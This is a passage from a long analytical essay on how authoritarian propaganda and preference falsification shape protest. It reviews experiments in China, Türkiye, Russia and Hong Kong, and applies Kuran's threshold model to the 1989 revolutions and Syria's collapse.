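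Participants may also have become more careful about what they told a researcher. Their lower ratings of their country are evidence against this, since frightened people would probably have given higher ones. But admitting to planning a protest is more dangerous than admitting to dissatisfaction, so some participants might have said they were dissatisfied while hiding any plans to protest.

Huang argues that hard propaganda may deter protest now but make people like the government less, which becomes dangerous if its power later falters. He calls this combination a pathology. He suggests that governments use hard propaganda anyway because they sometimes need a quick effect and because lower-level officials find it easier to produce than anything subtle. The second reason fits poorly with the theory that such propaganda displays strength. If officials write stilted slogans because they are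 used to them, the slogans take little effort to write, and the evidence of strength must lie in getting them onto every wall and screen.

### What people think propaganda does to others

Later experiments in China have not simply confirmed Huang's result. In one, conducted in July and August 2018, 895 internet users each saw either one of four state media items or none. The items included a polished one-minute video about China's progress, an article calling China the world's largest democracy, and another about the worldwide popularity of a book by Xi.

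None of the four changed participants' own view of the government's ability to keep the country stable or made them less willing to protest overall. Signalling theory predicts both effects, so these null results count against it, although at least the video was softer than anything Huang used in 2016.

The propaganda did change what participants thought about other people. When asked how an average person would answer after seeing the same material, they gave estimates of support for the government that were 9.2 percentage points higher than in the control group, while their own support rose by only 3.9 points. They also expected others to be less willing to protest. A statistical analysis suggested that this expectation made them less willing to protest themselves, but that for two of the four messages a direct effect in the opposite direction cancelled this out. The analysis assumes that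 nothing else influenced both their expectations of others and their own willingness to protest, which nobody can fully check.

This mechanism differs from the one the Carters propose, in which everybody sees through the propaganda and knows that everybody else does. The participants in 2018 seem to have thought that the propaganda had partly worked on others, and to have overestimated how much. Propaganda can deter people in this way only if they can imagine somebody else believing it. An article about a popular book might be plausible enough, but few Syrians can have worried that their neighbours really thought Assad was the premier pharmacist. So the two mechanisms probably involve different kinds of propaganda.

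### When the official line reverses

The experiments of 2016 and 2018 took place in calm periods. In late 2022, after nationwide protests, the Chinese government abandoned nearly all of its COVID restrictions within weeks, having defended them for almost three years. For *Twisted tongue*, Yang and Zhu (2025) surveyed 3,314 people that December and showed most of them real excerpts from Xinhua reports.

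One group read a commanding, slogan-filled report in favour of reopening. A second group read the same report after an equally forceful one from November, in which Xi called for unwavering commitment to the old policy. Two more groups read gentler versions that cited experts and data. The control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to join a protest against a hypothetical local lockdown.

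The hard report on reopening lowered willingness to protest by 0.088 points, which could easily be due to chance. The two contradictory hard reports together lowered it by 0.230 points, or about 0.04 on Huang's scale from 0 to 1. The gentler reports did not lower willingness to protest, and when they contradicted each other, people thought worse of the government's handling of the pandemic.

Yang and Zhu suggest that the contradiction made the party's dominance more obvious, because the party could take a firm position in November and the opposite one in December. This is close to the Carters' claim about absurdity. But the gap between 0.088 and 0.230 is not much larger than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the contradiction may not have caused it.

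The hard report on reopening also made participants more likely to think that the state would regard a protest against a local lockdown as rightful. This makes sense because the central government now agreed with the protesters. A display of strength can apparently encourage people to defy local officials if it shows that the officials' superiors no longer agree with them.

### Portraits, soldiers and election campaigns

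The clearest negative result comes from the United Arab Emirates, where portraits of the rulers are common. In *The Effects of Authoritarian Iconography* (2016), Bush, Erlich, Prather and colleagues tested in a laboratory experiment there whether images of state leaders made people more compliant or more supportive of the regime. They registered their research design in advance and considered legitimacy, self-interest and coercion as reasons the images might work. They found no meaningful evidence that the images increased compliance or support.

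A defender of signalling theory could reasonably attribute the result in the Emirates to familiarity, since somebody who passes a dozen portraits on the way to the laboratory learns nothing from one more. But Huang's participants had also lived with state propaganda all their lives, and three short messages seemed to affect them. If familiarity explains the result in the Emirates, it should have weakened the one in China too. A better defence might be that a portrait makes no claim, so people who tolerate it haven't gone along with anything absurd.

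In *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues summarise experiments with more forceful images in three countries. In Venezuela in 2020, they compared a coercive government image with a more neutral one. In Türkiye, they showed some people official videos celebrating national strength, including one that focused on the defeat of the 2016 coup attempt, and showed others slideshows of nature. In both countries, they then asked government opponents whether they would join an anti-government protest.

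In Venezuela in 2020 and in Türkiye in late 2022, the propaganda reduced opponents' stated willingness to protest by six to seven percentage points. When the researchers repeated the Turkish experiment in April and May 2023, during a fiercely contested presidential campaign, the effect was zero.

The Turkish videos made opponents more anxious, which tends to keep people at home, but also angrier, which tends to bring them out. In 2023 the videos did so about as strongly as before, so these feelings alone can't explain why they stopped deterring people. The researchers suspect that opponents were already mobilised and could see that others were too. That would fit the teacher in Damascus, who was as frightened as ever but would have stayed away from the rally if thirty colleagues had. It's also possible that one more video added little because people were already seeing so much propaganda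 during the campaign, or that the most cautious opponents avoided the survey.

The Turkish surveys also revealed a problem that could affect all such experiments. In 2022, half of the opponents who had watched the propaganda thought that the government was behind the survey, compared with 16 per cent of those who had watched scenes of nature. Some of the six or seven points might therefore come from people who had not changed their plans but had become warier of the questionnaire. The researchers compared people who suspected the government with those who did not and found broadly similar results, which makes the problem less worrying but does not remove it.

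The same sort of coercive image had the opposite effect in the United States during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, making opponents of President Trump's administration more willing to protest. Lutscher and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders who copy such propaganda should expect resistance, particularly in polarised societies.

This makes sense if the image deters people only where they expect the government to punish protesters harshly, and elsewhere only angers them. But Americans in the summer of 2020 were living through one of the largest protest movements in their history, as well as in a democracy. The image might have affected them differently in a quiet year, just as the Turkish videos had different effects a few months apart.

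The experiments suggest that displays of power can slightly deter opponents of an authoritarian government in calm times. The effect did not appear everywhere, and none of the later studies repeated Huang's experiment with the same messages. The images from Venezuela, Türkiye and the United States celebrated force or national strength, which citizens could believe in. The poem about Xi's back and the reversal of COVID policy are much closer to the unbelievable praise of the Syrian cult.

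### Watching a display and taking part in one

Most of these studies asked people what they would do, minutes after they had seen something on a screen. People may later stay home after saying they might protest, or join a protest after ruling it out. The researchers had little choice, since inciting people to protest in a dictatorship would put participants in danger. Only the Carters' newspaper data cover actual protests, and there the researchers could not control who saw what.

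Experiments with a single exposure also reveal little about the effect of a lifetime of propaganda. *Framing Foreign Aid*, by Shen and Shuyan Huang, studied propaganda about China's aid to other countries and found that sustained propaganda shapes people's existing attitudes and reduces the effect of any further message. No control group in China has lived without propaganda, so the experiments measure only the effect of adding one more item to thousands. That effect could be tiny even if the thousands had a large effect together, or because propaganda never does much.

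Participants in the experiments also read the poem alone, and nobody else knows that they have read it. This hardly matters for Huang's theory, since a person can think about the government's strength by herself. But if the effect depends on common knowledge, as the Carters believe, the experiments leave out the most important condition. The villagers in Oaxaca responded to the soap opera only when they heard it together.

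Above all, the participants only watched, whereas Syrians held up the placards themselves. Reading about a television gala doesn't require learning slogans, and no headmaster records who has done it. In the experiments with wine and a meaningless essay, people did perform in front of others, but they had no government to fear.

The students in Huang's study most closely resemble citizens who act "as if" they believe. They attended compulsory courses for several semesters and had to reproduce official doctrine in exams that few of them took seriously. But cause and effect are also hardest to separate in this study. Comparing otherwise similar schools or workplaces that started compulsory ceremonies in different years might separate them better, if a government had left good enough records.

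### How much of the Syrian case signalling explains

Wedeen asks why a poor government would spend money on rituals that nobody believed. One answer, from signalling theory, is that the expense showed the government's strength. Any government could have had a cheap cult, but on this view, one that could spend money on posters instead of teachers' salaries and still get the teachers to march must be hard to remove.

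The theory only works if people have some doubt about the government's strength, and Syrians probably had more doubt just after Rif'at's attempt to take power than in quieter years. It also works less well if the absurd titles came from officials competing in flattery. Ordinary Syrians could then have concluded that those officials expected Assad to stay in power, but this is weaker evidence of the government's strength than a burden that only a strong government could bear.

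Signalling mainly explains the third of the six effects that Lawrence found in Wedeen's book, the display of obedience to onlookers. The guidelines for speech would have been useful even to people who were certain of the government's strength. When officials used a rally or a loyalty oath to see who refused, they were learning about citizens, whereas Huang's theory concerns what citizens learn about the government. Complicity and exhaustion, if the cult produced them, were effects on the people who performed rather than on onlookers. And Syrians could have grown used to Bashar's face without learning anything about the state's strength.

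The theory would have to be stretched to cover the soldiers who reported dreams of ladders of fire. They were, in a sense, sending signals to the officer and to one another, but they said what was safe and had not chosen a costly display in order to seem strong. The inequality about strong and weak governments does not apply to what they did.

Even the third effect involved more than Huang's theory describes. A government can broadcast *Xinwen Lianbo* with a few hundred employees and a transmitter, but a rally in Damascus needed tens of thousands of participants, so it also showed each Syrian that her neighbours would comply. Someone who already knew about the prisons probably learned more from that than from seeing what the government could afford.

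## Hidden preferences, long stability and sudden collapse

People who saw a full square in Damascus learned that their neighbours would comply, but not what would happen if some of them stopped. Most of Eastern Europe's communist governments lost power within a few months in 1989, after four decades of citizens marching and voting as required. That April, before any of them fell, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) had published an explanation of how this could happen, *Sparks and prairie fires*. He argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Their silence makes the government look unshakeable, even when a small event could bring it down.

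Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of perceived social pressure. He wanted to explain why some revolutions surprise even the people with the most at stake. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled the country, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. In spring 1978 the Shah's chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

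### What a person weighs before dissenting

Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which is how she would vote in a secret ballot, from her public preference, which is whether she supports the government or the opposition in front of others. Her public choice depends on how others will treat her and on how much she minds misrepresenting herself.

Let *x* be her private preference, from 0 for someone wholly on the government's side to 1 for someone wholly on the opposition's. Let *S* be the share of people she expects to support the opposition openly. She joins the opposition if

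*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* and *f* are what she gets from being known as a supporter of the opposition or of the government, after allowing for any punishment. *N* is the satisfaction she gets from integrity, which is greater the closer her public position is to her private one. The condition is easier to interpret when rearranged:

*N*(*x*) − *N*(1 − *x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) − *F*(*S*).

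The left side is what she loses by suppressing her view, and the right side is what she loses by dissenting. The loss from dissent falls as *S* rises, because a larger opposition can offer its supporters more company and protection. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), who used thresholds to study collective behaviour, gave the example of a riot, where each person's risk of arrest falls as more people take part. A person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the two losses are equal.

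Suppose the penalty for open dissent is 10 units when nobody else dissents, and falls by one unit for every tenth of the population that does. A teacher who loses 3 units of integrity by keeping quiet will speak out once 70 per cent of people have done so. A colleague who hates pretending, and loses 8 units, will speak out once 20 per cent have.

Neither of them includes what she would gain from living under a better government. Kuran leaves this out because one person has almost no influence on whether the government falls, and she would enjoy the new one whether or not she had helped. An earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock also left out integrity, so it implied that everyone would change sides as soon as they stood to gain from it. Kuran points out that the Shah's supporters did not all switch at once. Some kept supporting him at great danger to themselves even after he had gone,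 presumably because they would have minded pretending the most.

### Ten people and one changed mind

Kuran's ten-person example shows how much can depend on one person's threshold. The table lists each person's threshold as a percentage, and each person makes up 10 per cent of the society. The bottom row shows a variation.

| | Thresholds | Open dissenters at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original society | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
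| Second person bolder | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| Second person bolder, third more cautious | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

In the original society, the person with a threshold of 0 dissents whatever anyone else does. This brings open opposition to 10 per cent, but the next two people will dissent only once it reaches 20 per cent, so it stays at 10.

Now suppose an official humiliates the second person, and her threshold drops to 10. She joins the first dissenter and brings the opposition to 20 per cent, which is enough for the third person, who brings it to 30, and so on. Eventually everyone is in open opposition except the tenth person, who would support the government in any circumstances. In the bottom row the second person is just as angry, but the third is slightly more cautious, and the opposition stops at two people.

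The average threshold is 47 per cent in the original society and 46 per cent after a bad day lowers the second person's threshold. Two countries could therefore have almost identical private opinions even if one has a revolution and the other keeps publicly supporting its regime. Havel's greengrocer is like the person with a threshold of 0, and his refusal matters only if someone else's threshold is low enough that one refusal leads her to refuse too.

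Nobody can know these thresholds in advance. People have good reason to hide them, and many probably don't know their own. Governments that measure opinion may also keep the results secret. *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) quotes in a footnote a reminder, printed in every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion, that the bulletin was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Even a poll that people answered honestly would show only how many of them disliked the government, but the outcome also depends on how many others must act before each of them will.

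Growing discontent therefore need not lead to revolt. In one of Kuran's diagrams, a fifth of the population privately wants everything the opposition stands for, yet everyone publicly supports the government. If instead the government suddenly becomes much less able to reward its supporters but few people privately want change, the opposition may rise to 5 per cent and stay there.

Kuran proposes a measure of a society's "revolutionary potential" for cases in which the opposition could settle at only two levels. It subtracts the jump in expected opposition needed to start a revolution from the rise in open opposition the revolution would bring, then divides the result by the largest rise possible. If a revolution would begin only once people expected 50 per cent to dissent, and 80 per cent would finally join, the potential is 0.3. If an expectation of 20 per cent is enough and everyone would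 join, it is 0.8. A visitor could not tell the two countries apart beforehand, because everyone in both still publicly supports the regime.

### Dangerous dissent and pointless dissent

*COU 4*, a University of Rochester teaching page on mass uprisings, explains that joining a protest of a handful of people can get you killed and may strengthen the regime, while joining thousands carries little personal risk and can bring the regime down. This summary is sensible but combines two reasons for staying at home, danger and futility, which enter the model in different places.

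The penalty for dissent includes danger. If longer prison sentences raise that penalty by 2 units at every crowd size, the teacher's threshold rises from 70 to 90 per cent and her colleague's from 20 to 40. An amnesty would lower both thresholds again.

Dissent can seem pointless to people who believe nobody else will join in. That belief changes *S* but not the thresholds. The colleague who needs 20 per cent to join in stays at home if she expects only 5, even if most of her neighbours are as ready as she is. Seeing a larger crowd than she expected would be enough for her to act, without any change in the law.

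Dissent can also seem pointless because the government would survive even if everyone joined, for instance if a foreign army would rescue it. The people in Kuran's model ignore the effect of their actions on the outcome, but they do respond to the danger of dissent. If the army will come however large the crowd is, a larger crowd no longer protects anyone, so dissent stops getting safer as *S* rises. Some people then have no threshold, because no crowd is large enough to make them join. The same would be true with non-human enforcers if the size of a crowd did not affect their readiness to act.

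Futility itself may also discourage real people from speaking out. Someone who thinks the authorities cannot be removed, as Yurchak thought many Russians do, may feel foolish rather than honest when she speaks out alone. The model would have to represent this as a smaller reward for integrity, which raises her threshold even if the police do nothing to her.

### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

In 1953 East Germans learned what the Soviet army could do when its tanks put down an uprising in their country. The army also put down an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. By the summer of 1989 the threat of Soviet intervention looked much weaker. Gorbachev had let Poland hold partly free elections in June, and in August a non-communist became its prime minister. On 11 September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and thousands crossed.

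In Leipzig, people began demonstrating on Mondays after prayers for peace at the Nikolai Church. About a thousand came in early September. Estimates of the later crowds vary, but the usual figures are about 70,000 on 9 October, 120,000 on 16 October and around 300,000 on 23 October, in a city of about half a million. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

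This growth fits the idea that each crowd brought out people who had been waiting for one of that size. *Now out of Never* argues that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising, and had given governments they privately despised "an aura of invincibility". People could see from each Monday's crowd that those chances were a little better than they had thought.

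On 9 October the authorities had assembled armed police and militia, and many people expected a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and the security forces held back. The people who came a week later therefore knew that 70,000 others had been willing to march and that nobody had shot at them. The first fact raised *S* and the second made dissent seem less dangerous, and we can't tell from crowd sizes alone which mattered more. If the police had opened fire, the demonstrations might well have ended that night.

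Kuran himself gives some weight to who was in charge in Moscow. In a footnote he suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the Red Army. The speed of the cascades may therefore have helped them succeed.

The most dramatic reversal came in Romania. On 21 December the authorities assembled a large crowd in Bucharest to cheer Ceaușescu, and state television broadcast the rally live. People began to jeer, and viewers saw him falter. Such a rally would normally have shown Romanians that everyone still complied, but this one showed them open dissent. Soldiers decided much of what followed, however, and the army had begun to change sides before Ceaușescu fled by helicopter on 22 December.

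### Syria in 2011: revolt, support and silence

Syrians had hidden their opinions for about as long as East Europeans had. In March 2011, protests began in the southern city of Daraa after security forces arrested and tortured boys for writing anti-government graffiti. The protests spread to much of the country within weeks. Many protesters were saying in public for the first time what they had long said only in private or not at all.

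Up to this point Kuran's account fits well. But the government drew large crowds of its own, and some of its support lasted through years of war. Kuran had set aside regime changes brought about by long civil wars, though he thought a refined version of his model could cover them. The model can also produce an opposition that stops halfway, but it less clearly explains why this one did.

According to MERIP's review of *Authoritarian Apprehensions*, Wedeen argues that an ambivalent "silent majority", which supported neither side, did most to shape the early course of the Syrian uprising, because Damascus and Aleppo saw no protests on the scale of those elsewhere. She doubts that class, sect, brainwashing or even coercion can adequately explain this. In the decade before 2011, Bashar al-Assad's market reforms had brought shopping malls, cappuccinos and programmes for young entrepreneurs, and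 many people had become attached to the hope of the better life these seemed to promise.

She also thinks uncertainty helped people avoid taking sides. For example, many Syrians heard that loyalists had murdered Ibrahim Qashoush, the supposed author of a popular revolutionary song, and cut his vocal cords. State television replied that he had not written the song and was a government informant whom the opposition had killed. Somebody who wanted to stay out of politics could tell herself that nobody knew what had happened, and feel less obliged to be outraged.

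Kuran's model leaves out people who support neither side. He assumes that people with moderate views do better by supporting one side than by standing apart, because political movements treat independents harshly. He called this a simplification, and it may be a reasonable one for a country close to revolution. But in Damascus in 2011, keeping quiet seems to have been the most comfortable choice for a great many people.

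MERIP's reviewer notes that Wedeen's book contains less direct observation of ordinary Syrians than her earlier work and relies more on films and television. That makes it hard to know how much of the quiet in Damascus came from hope and how much from the fear that Ismail's and Pearlman's interviewees described at length.

Kuran also places opinion on a single line from the government to the opposition. A Christian shopkeeper in Aleppo might have privately despised Assad but feared an Islamist government more. As Islamist groups grew stronger among the rebels, he could have become less willing to join the rebellion. The threshold model, however, assumes that a growing opposition always becomes more attractive. If he then hung up Assad's portrait, he would have done so partly for show and partly because he sincerely considered Assad the lesser evil.

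### The eleven days in 2024

By 2020 the war had reached a stalemate. Assad again controlled most of Syria's large cities, thanks largely to Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed ground forces, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. On 27 November 2024 an alliance led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from its base in the north-west. It held most of Aleppo by 30 November, took Hama on 5 December and entered Homs two days later. Armed groups in the south also rose up. Assad fled to Russia on 8 December, ending his family's 54-year rule.

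The collapse in Syria was as sudden as those of 1989, but it does not look like a cascade among citizens. In Leipzig the government gave way to crowds, whereas in Syria crowds mostly appeared after the army had left. Demonstrators did not drive the army out of Aleppo, and in Hama people pulled down a large statue of Hafez al-Assad only after the soldiers had gone. The south is a partial exception, because residents of Suwayda had been holding open protests since August 2023.

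A cascade among soldiers is more plausible. A conscript at a checkpoint outside Hama can hold his position if the units on either side hold theirs. If they leave, he is likely to die without saving it, so his decision depends on what he expects them to do, much as the teacher's decision about the rally did. News that Aleppo had fallen in three days would have changed that expectation along the whole front. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, which in Kuran's terms increased the reward for staying loyal. But it could do little to keep a soldier in place if he already expected the units beside him to run.

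The loss of foreign backing also mattered. Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership that autumn. Russian aircraft bombed the rebels in the first days, but neither Russia nor Iran sent help on the scale that had rescued Assad before. Soldiers who knew this had more reason to expect defeat, and so to expect one another to leave.

The weakness of Assad's allies helps explain why he was likely to lose a long war, but it is a poorer explanation of why he lost in eleven days. His army had kept fighting through four years of heavy losses before Russia intervened in 2015, though it had help from Iran and Hezbollah. Most likely, his allies' weakness made the government vulnerable, and his soldiers' unwillingness to fight made it fall so fast. Some units may simply have been beaten, however, because the rebels had become better organised and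 used drones effectively.

If this is right, displays of obedience were of limited use to the Assads. Soldiers who had heard their comrades recite dreams of ladders of fire still could not tell whether those men would stay in a trench after the next unit had left, because a man risks almost nothing by reciting a dream but may die if he stays. Even after decades of parades, both the soldiers and the president may have had no idea how many would fight.

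The celebrations after 8 December are not good evidence of what people had thought earlier, either. Kuran (1990) points out in *Private and Public Preferences* that someone who joins a riot against the government may want a new government, or may only think it dangerous not to join. A shopkeeper who tore down Assad's portrait that morning might have hated him for thirty years, or might have worried about being the last in the street to have one.

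### Does the model explain too much?

If a government survives, Kuran can say that the thresholds were too high, and if it falls, that they were low enough. Nobody observed the thresholds beforehand, so neither explanation can be refuted. Researchers have also used related models to explain very different events, which adds to the suspicion that such models could fit any outcome. Macy and Evtushenko list revolutions, school shootings, crime sprees, failed share offerings and audiences that start to boo.

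Kuran would accept part of this. He predicted that revolutions would keep surprising people, and his theory implies that nobody will be able to date the next one. But the theory still rules some things out. If discontent led directly to revolt, the two should rise and fall together, and Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Evidence that private opinion changed only in the last weeks before a revolution would count against him, because people would have had little to hide before then. This is difficult to check, but possible where secret polls survive.

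*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes Kuran's theory as incompletely specified and turns it into a computer simulation in which citizens differ in how much they know about the rest of the system. With some refinements, the simulation produced the rare but sweeping cascades that Kuran wanted to explain. This shows that the theory is coherent, but a simulation can't show that real revolutions happen for the same reason.

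Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, makes a similar point about the networks that modellers often add. Because the modeller assumes the network from the start, no number of simulations can show that society works like a network, though it is reasonable to think that friends affect a person's threshold more than distant strangers do.

A more damaging criticism is that Kuran concentrates on crowds when generals and ministers may matter more. He does weight people differently, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, and a small but influential group could carry out a revolution alone. He also cites Plato's view that revolutions happen only when division or defeat has weakened the ruling class. Tullock thought that horrendously inefficient governments, such as those of Albania and North Korea, could last indefinitely if their elites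 stayed united.

The weights only partly answer the criticism, because Kuran also assumes that each person treats her own influence as negligible. That is reasonable for a conscript outside Hama but not for the commander of the capital's garrison. If the commander changes sides, the government may fall that evening, so he has to think about what will replace it and whether he will have a place in it. He can also bargain privately with other commanders, which a crowd of 70,000 cannot do. Threshold models were used to explain sudden escalations in protest, as *Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime* (Walder and Lu, 2017) notes, but an escalation leads to collapse only if the people with the weapons allow it.

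### When perceived popularity changes private opinion

Kuran's 1989 model assumes that learning what others think can change what people say, but not their private preferences. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in Russia, using four surveys between November 2020 and September 2021.

President Putin's approval rating was then a little above 60 per cent, a clear majority but well below the 80 per cent or more he had enjoyed for almost four years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The researchers could therefore truthfully describe it as high or low. They told some participants that a strong and stable majority supported him. They told others that only a little over 60 per cent did, and that his rating was lower than in recent years. A control group received neither message. Then they asked everyone whether they supported the president.

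The message about low popularity reduced support by 6 to 11 percentage points, while the one about high popularity had no significant effect in any of the surveys.

On Kuran's account, people who heard that Putin was less popular might simply have felt freer to admit what they already thought. To check this, the researchers also ran a list experiment in the largest survey. Each participant saw a list of political figures and reported only how many of them he supported. Half the lists included Putin, so the difference between the average counts estimates his support without anyone revealing his own view. By this measure, the message about low popularity cut support by 12 points, almost the same as the 11 points found by direct questioning in the same survey. Buckley and colleagues conclude that people had sincerely changed their minds.

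The 12-point estimate is less precise than the direct one, and nobody knows how long such a change lasts. The researchers suggest that good news about Putin had no effect because most people already believed it. But their evidence is that about 42 per cent of Russians in December 2021 thought a majority supported him, so it should have been news to more than half. They also suggest that people may just pay more attention to bad news.

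If the result holds, looking popular wins a government some real supporters and keeps some opponents quiet. Support won this way would also make collapses faster. In the ten-person society, each new dissenter moves only people who already dislike the government enough. If some of the others like it mainly because it seems popular, each new dissenter also lowers their opinion of it, and therefore their thresholds. Buckley and colleagues expect such support to disappear more abruptly than support based on intimidation or ideology.

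After a regime collapses, it is harder to tell what people really thought of it. A woman who stops supporting the president the week he starts to lose may later remember having always disliked him. She may have been hiding that dislike, or she may have formed it only that week.

### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

Almost everything in Kuran's account depends on the assumption that people are more willing to protest when they expect more others to. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Protests as Strategic Games*, before the democracy march then held in Hong Kong every 1 July.

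A week before the march in 2016, researchers asked more than 1,200 students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought would. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen two-thirds that 17 per cent of the students in the study were planning to attend. This raised forecasts of how many would actually go by about 4.5 percentage points among those who had guessed less than 17 per cent, and lowered them by about 9.5 points among those who had guessed more. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked all the students whether they had gone.

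Students were less likely to march after learning that more of the others planned to, and more likely after learning that fewer did. A threshold model predicts the opposite. The students might have concealed their attendance, though the march had been peaceful and most of them seemed willing, in a separate test, to state fairly radical political opinions openly. A wish to please the researchers would probably have pushed the result the other way.

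Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. If the march needed a certain number of people to succeed, a student who heard that plenty were coming could leave it to them. Students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. And marching in a small crowd may better show a student's friends how committed she is. The first reason conflicts with Kuran's assumption that people ignore their own effect on the outcome, since a student who thought her presence made no difference would have no reason to stay away just because others were going. The second means that dissent can become riskier as the crowd grows, at least up to a point.

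Only 3 per cent of the participants went to the march, so the result depends on the decisions of a few dozen people. The march was also an annual event in a city that still protected rights of association and expression, and a student who missed it could go the following year. Cantoni and colleagues think that people are more likely to wait for one another, as Kuran assumed, in a single confrontation that will end with a dictator's fall or the movement's defeat. The demonstrators in Leipzig on 9 October faced something close to that.

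Hong Kong still had very large protests, even though people there tended to leave protesting to others. In June 2019, five months after the study appeared, a protest against a proposed law on extradition to mainland China drew nearly two million people, by the organisers' estimate.

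## How much disbelief there was, and how anyone can tell

Kuran's explanation of sudden regime collapse and Wedeen's explanation of the Syrian cult both assume that many people privately rejected what they said in public. If most Syrians had revered Hafez al-Assad, a full square in Damascus would mainly have shown that he was popular. The assumption is hard to check, because anyone careful enough to fake enthusiasm at a rally will probably be careful with an interviewer too.

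### Why the usual evidence misleads

Ordinary surveys tend to overstate support for an authoritarian government. A woman in Voronezh who disapproves of the president gains nothing by telling a stranger so, and she may say she approves or decline the interview. The sociologist Grigory Yudin writes in *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (2024) that people commonly complain about both problems with political polls.

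Refusals can distort a survey even if everyone who takes part is truthful. Suppose half a country supports the president, and 60 per cent of his supporters agree to an interview but only 40 per cent of everyone else. His support among the people interviewed will then be 60 per cent. Something similar may have happened in Russia. According to Re: Russia's *How Much Has The Bubble of Support Deflated?*, an analysis of polls up to spring 2026, critics of the authorities were at least twice as likely as loyal citizens to think that answering a pollster was risky. Before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, about 40 per cent of people interviewed by Levada, an independent Russian pollster, said they had voted for the ruling party in 2021. Afterwards more than 50 per cent said so. Some may have misreported their vote, but Re: Russia thinks it more likely that loyal citizens made up a larger share of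 the people who still answered.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) used the share of people who skip questions about their government as a sign of concealment. In many autocracies this share is no higher than in democracies, which casts some doubt on the idea that citizens there are secretly hostile. But low rates of skipping are fairly weak evidence of sincerity, because a frightened person can claim to support the government, which is safer and attracts less attention than skipping the question.

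Conversations with trusted contacts probably overstate disbelief. People who befriend a foreign researcher may well be more sceptical than their neighbours, and they introduce her to friends who think as they do. Someone who rather likes the president might also laugh along with friends who are mocking him. Wedeen reduced this bias by interviewing officials as well as dissidents, but she still depended on people who were willing to talk to her.

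Jokes are good evidence that people recognised a claim as absurd, because the jokes would not work otherwise, but they are poor evidence of hostility to the regime. Devout Catholics tell jokes about popes, and people who collect political jokes naturally keep the daring ones.

After a regime collapses, people's recollections of it tend to shift with prevailing opinion. Yurchak found that many Russians in the 1990s overstated their past opposition, and people who later became nostalgic for the Soviet Union might have exaggerated how much they had once believed in it.

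A free election soon after the collapse is a better guide, because people can vote honestly in secret. East Germany's renamed communist party won 16 per cent of the vote in the country's first free election, in March 1990. Three months later, Bulgaria's renamed communists won 47 per cent and a majority of seats. Both countries had held parades and near-unanimous elections for forty years, so similar rituals can evidently accompany very different levels of real support. However, these results don't measure what people believed in 1985, because voters were choosing a future government, and many East Germans mainly wanted quick unification with West Germany.

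Most of the evidence for mass disbelief in Syria therefore comes from methods that probably exaggerate it. Researchers studying today's autocracies have tried to measure disbelief more accurately with list experiments, the method also used to check whether Russians had sincerely changed their minds about Putin.

### How a list experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know how many people in a country admire the president. They divide 2,000 people at random into two equal groups. Each person in one group reads four harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day" and "I have a brother", and says how many are true of her, but not which ones. People in the other group do the same with those four statements plus "I admire the president".

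The first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 2.45. Because the groups were assigned at random, both should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.55 then comes from the added statement, so an estimated 55 per cent admire the president. If 80 per cent say they do when asked directly, about 25 per cent of respondents appear to have said it without meaning it.

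The main drawback of the list experiment is that its estimate is imprecise. If the standard deviation of the answers in each group is about 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or roughly 0.045, so the true share could plausibly be from 46 to 64 per cent. A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of only 2.5 points either way. Halving the list experiment's margin would take four times as many people.

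People also tend to undercount the items on a list, and a note in *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016) explains how this biases the estimate. If the chance that a person counts any given item falls by *p*, the average count is too low by 4*p* for the short list and by 5*p* for the long one, so the difference between them is too low by *p*. In the note's example, a *p* of 0.10 would turn an estimate of 55 per cent into 45. Researchers call this artificial deflation. It is easy to mistake for preference falsification, because both make the list estimate lower than the direct answers.

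Fear can also push the estimate up. For someone who agrees with none of the five statements, the true answer is "zero", which would reveal that she doesn't admire the president. If she says "one" to be safe, the researchers count one admirer too many.

### Putin, Castro and the war in Ukraine

The best-known list experiments on an authoritarian leader concern Vladimir Putin. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) compare surveys they carried out between 2015 and 2022, each with about 1,600 Russians. In January 2015, people shown a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while people shown the same list plus Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent who said they did when asked directly. The researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly genuine.

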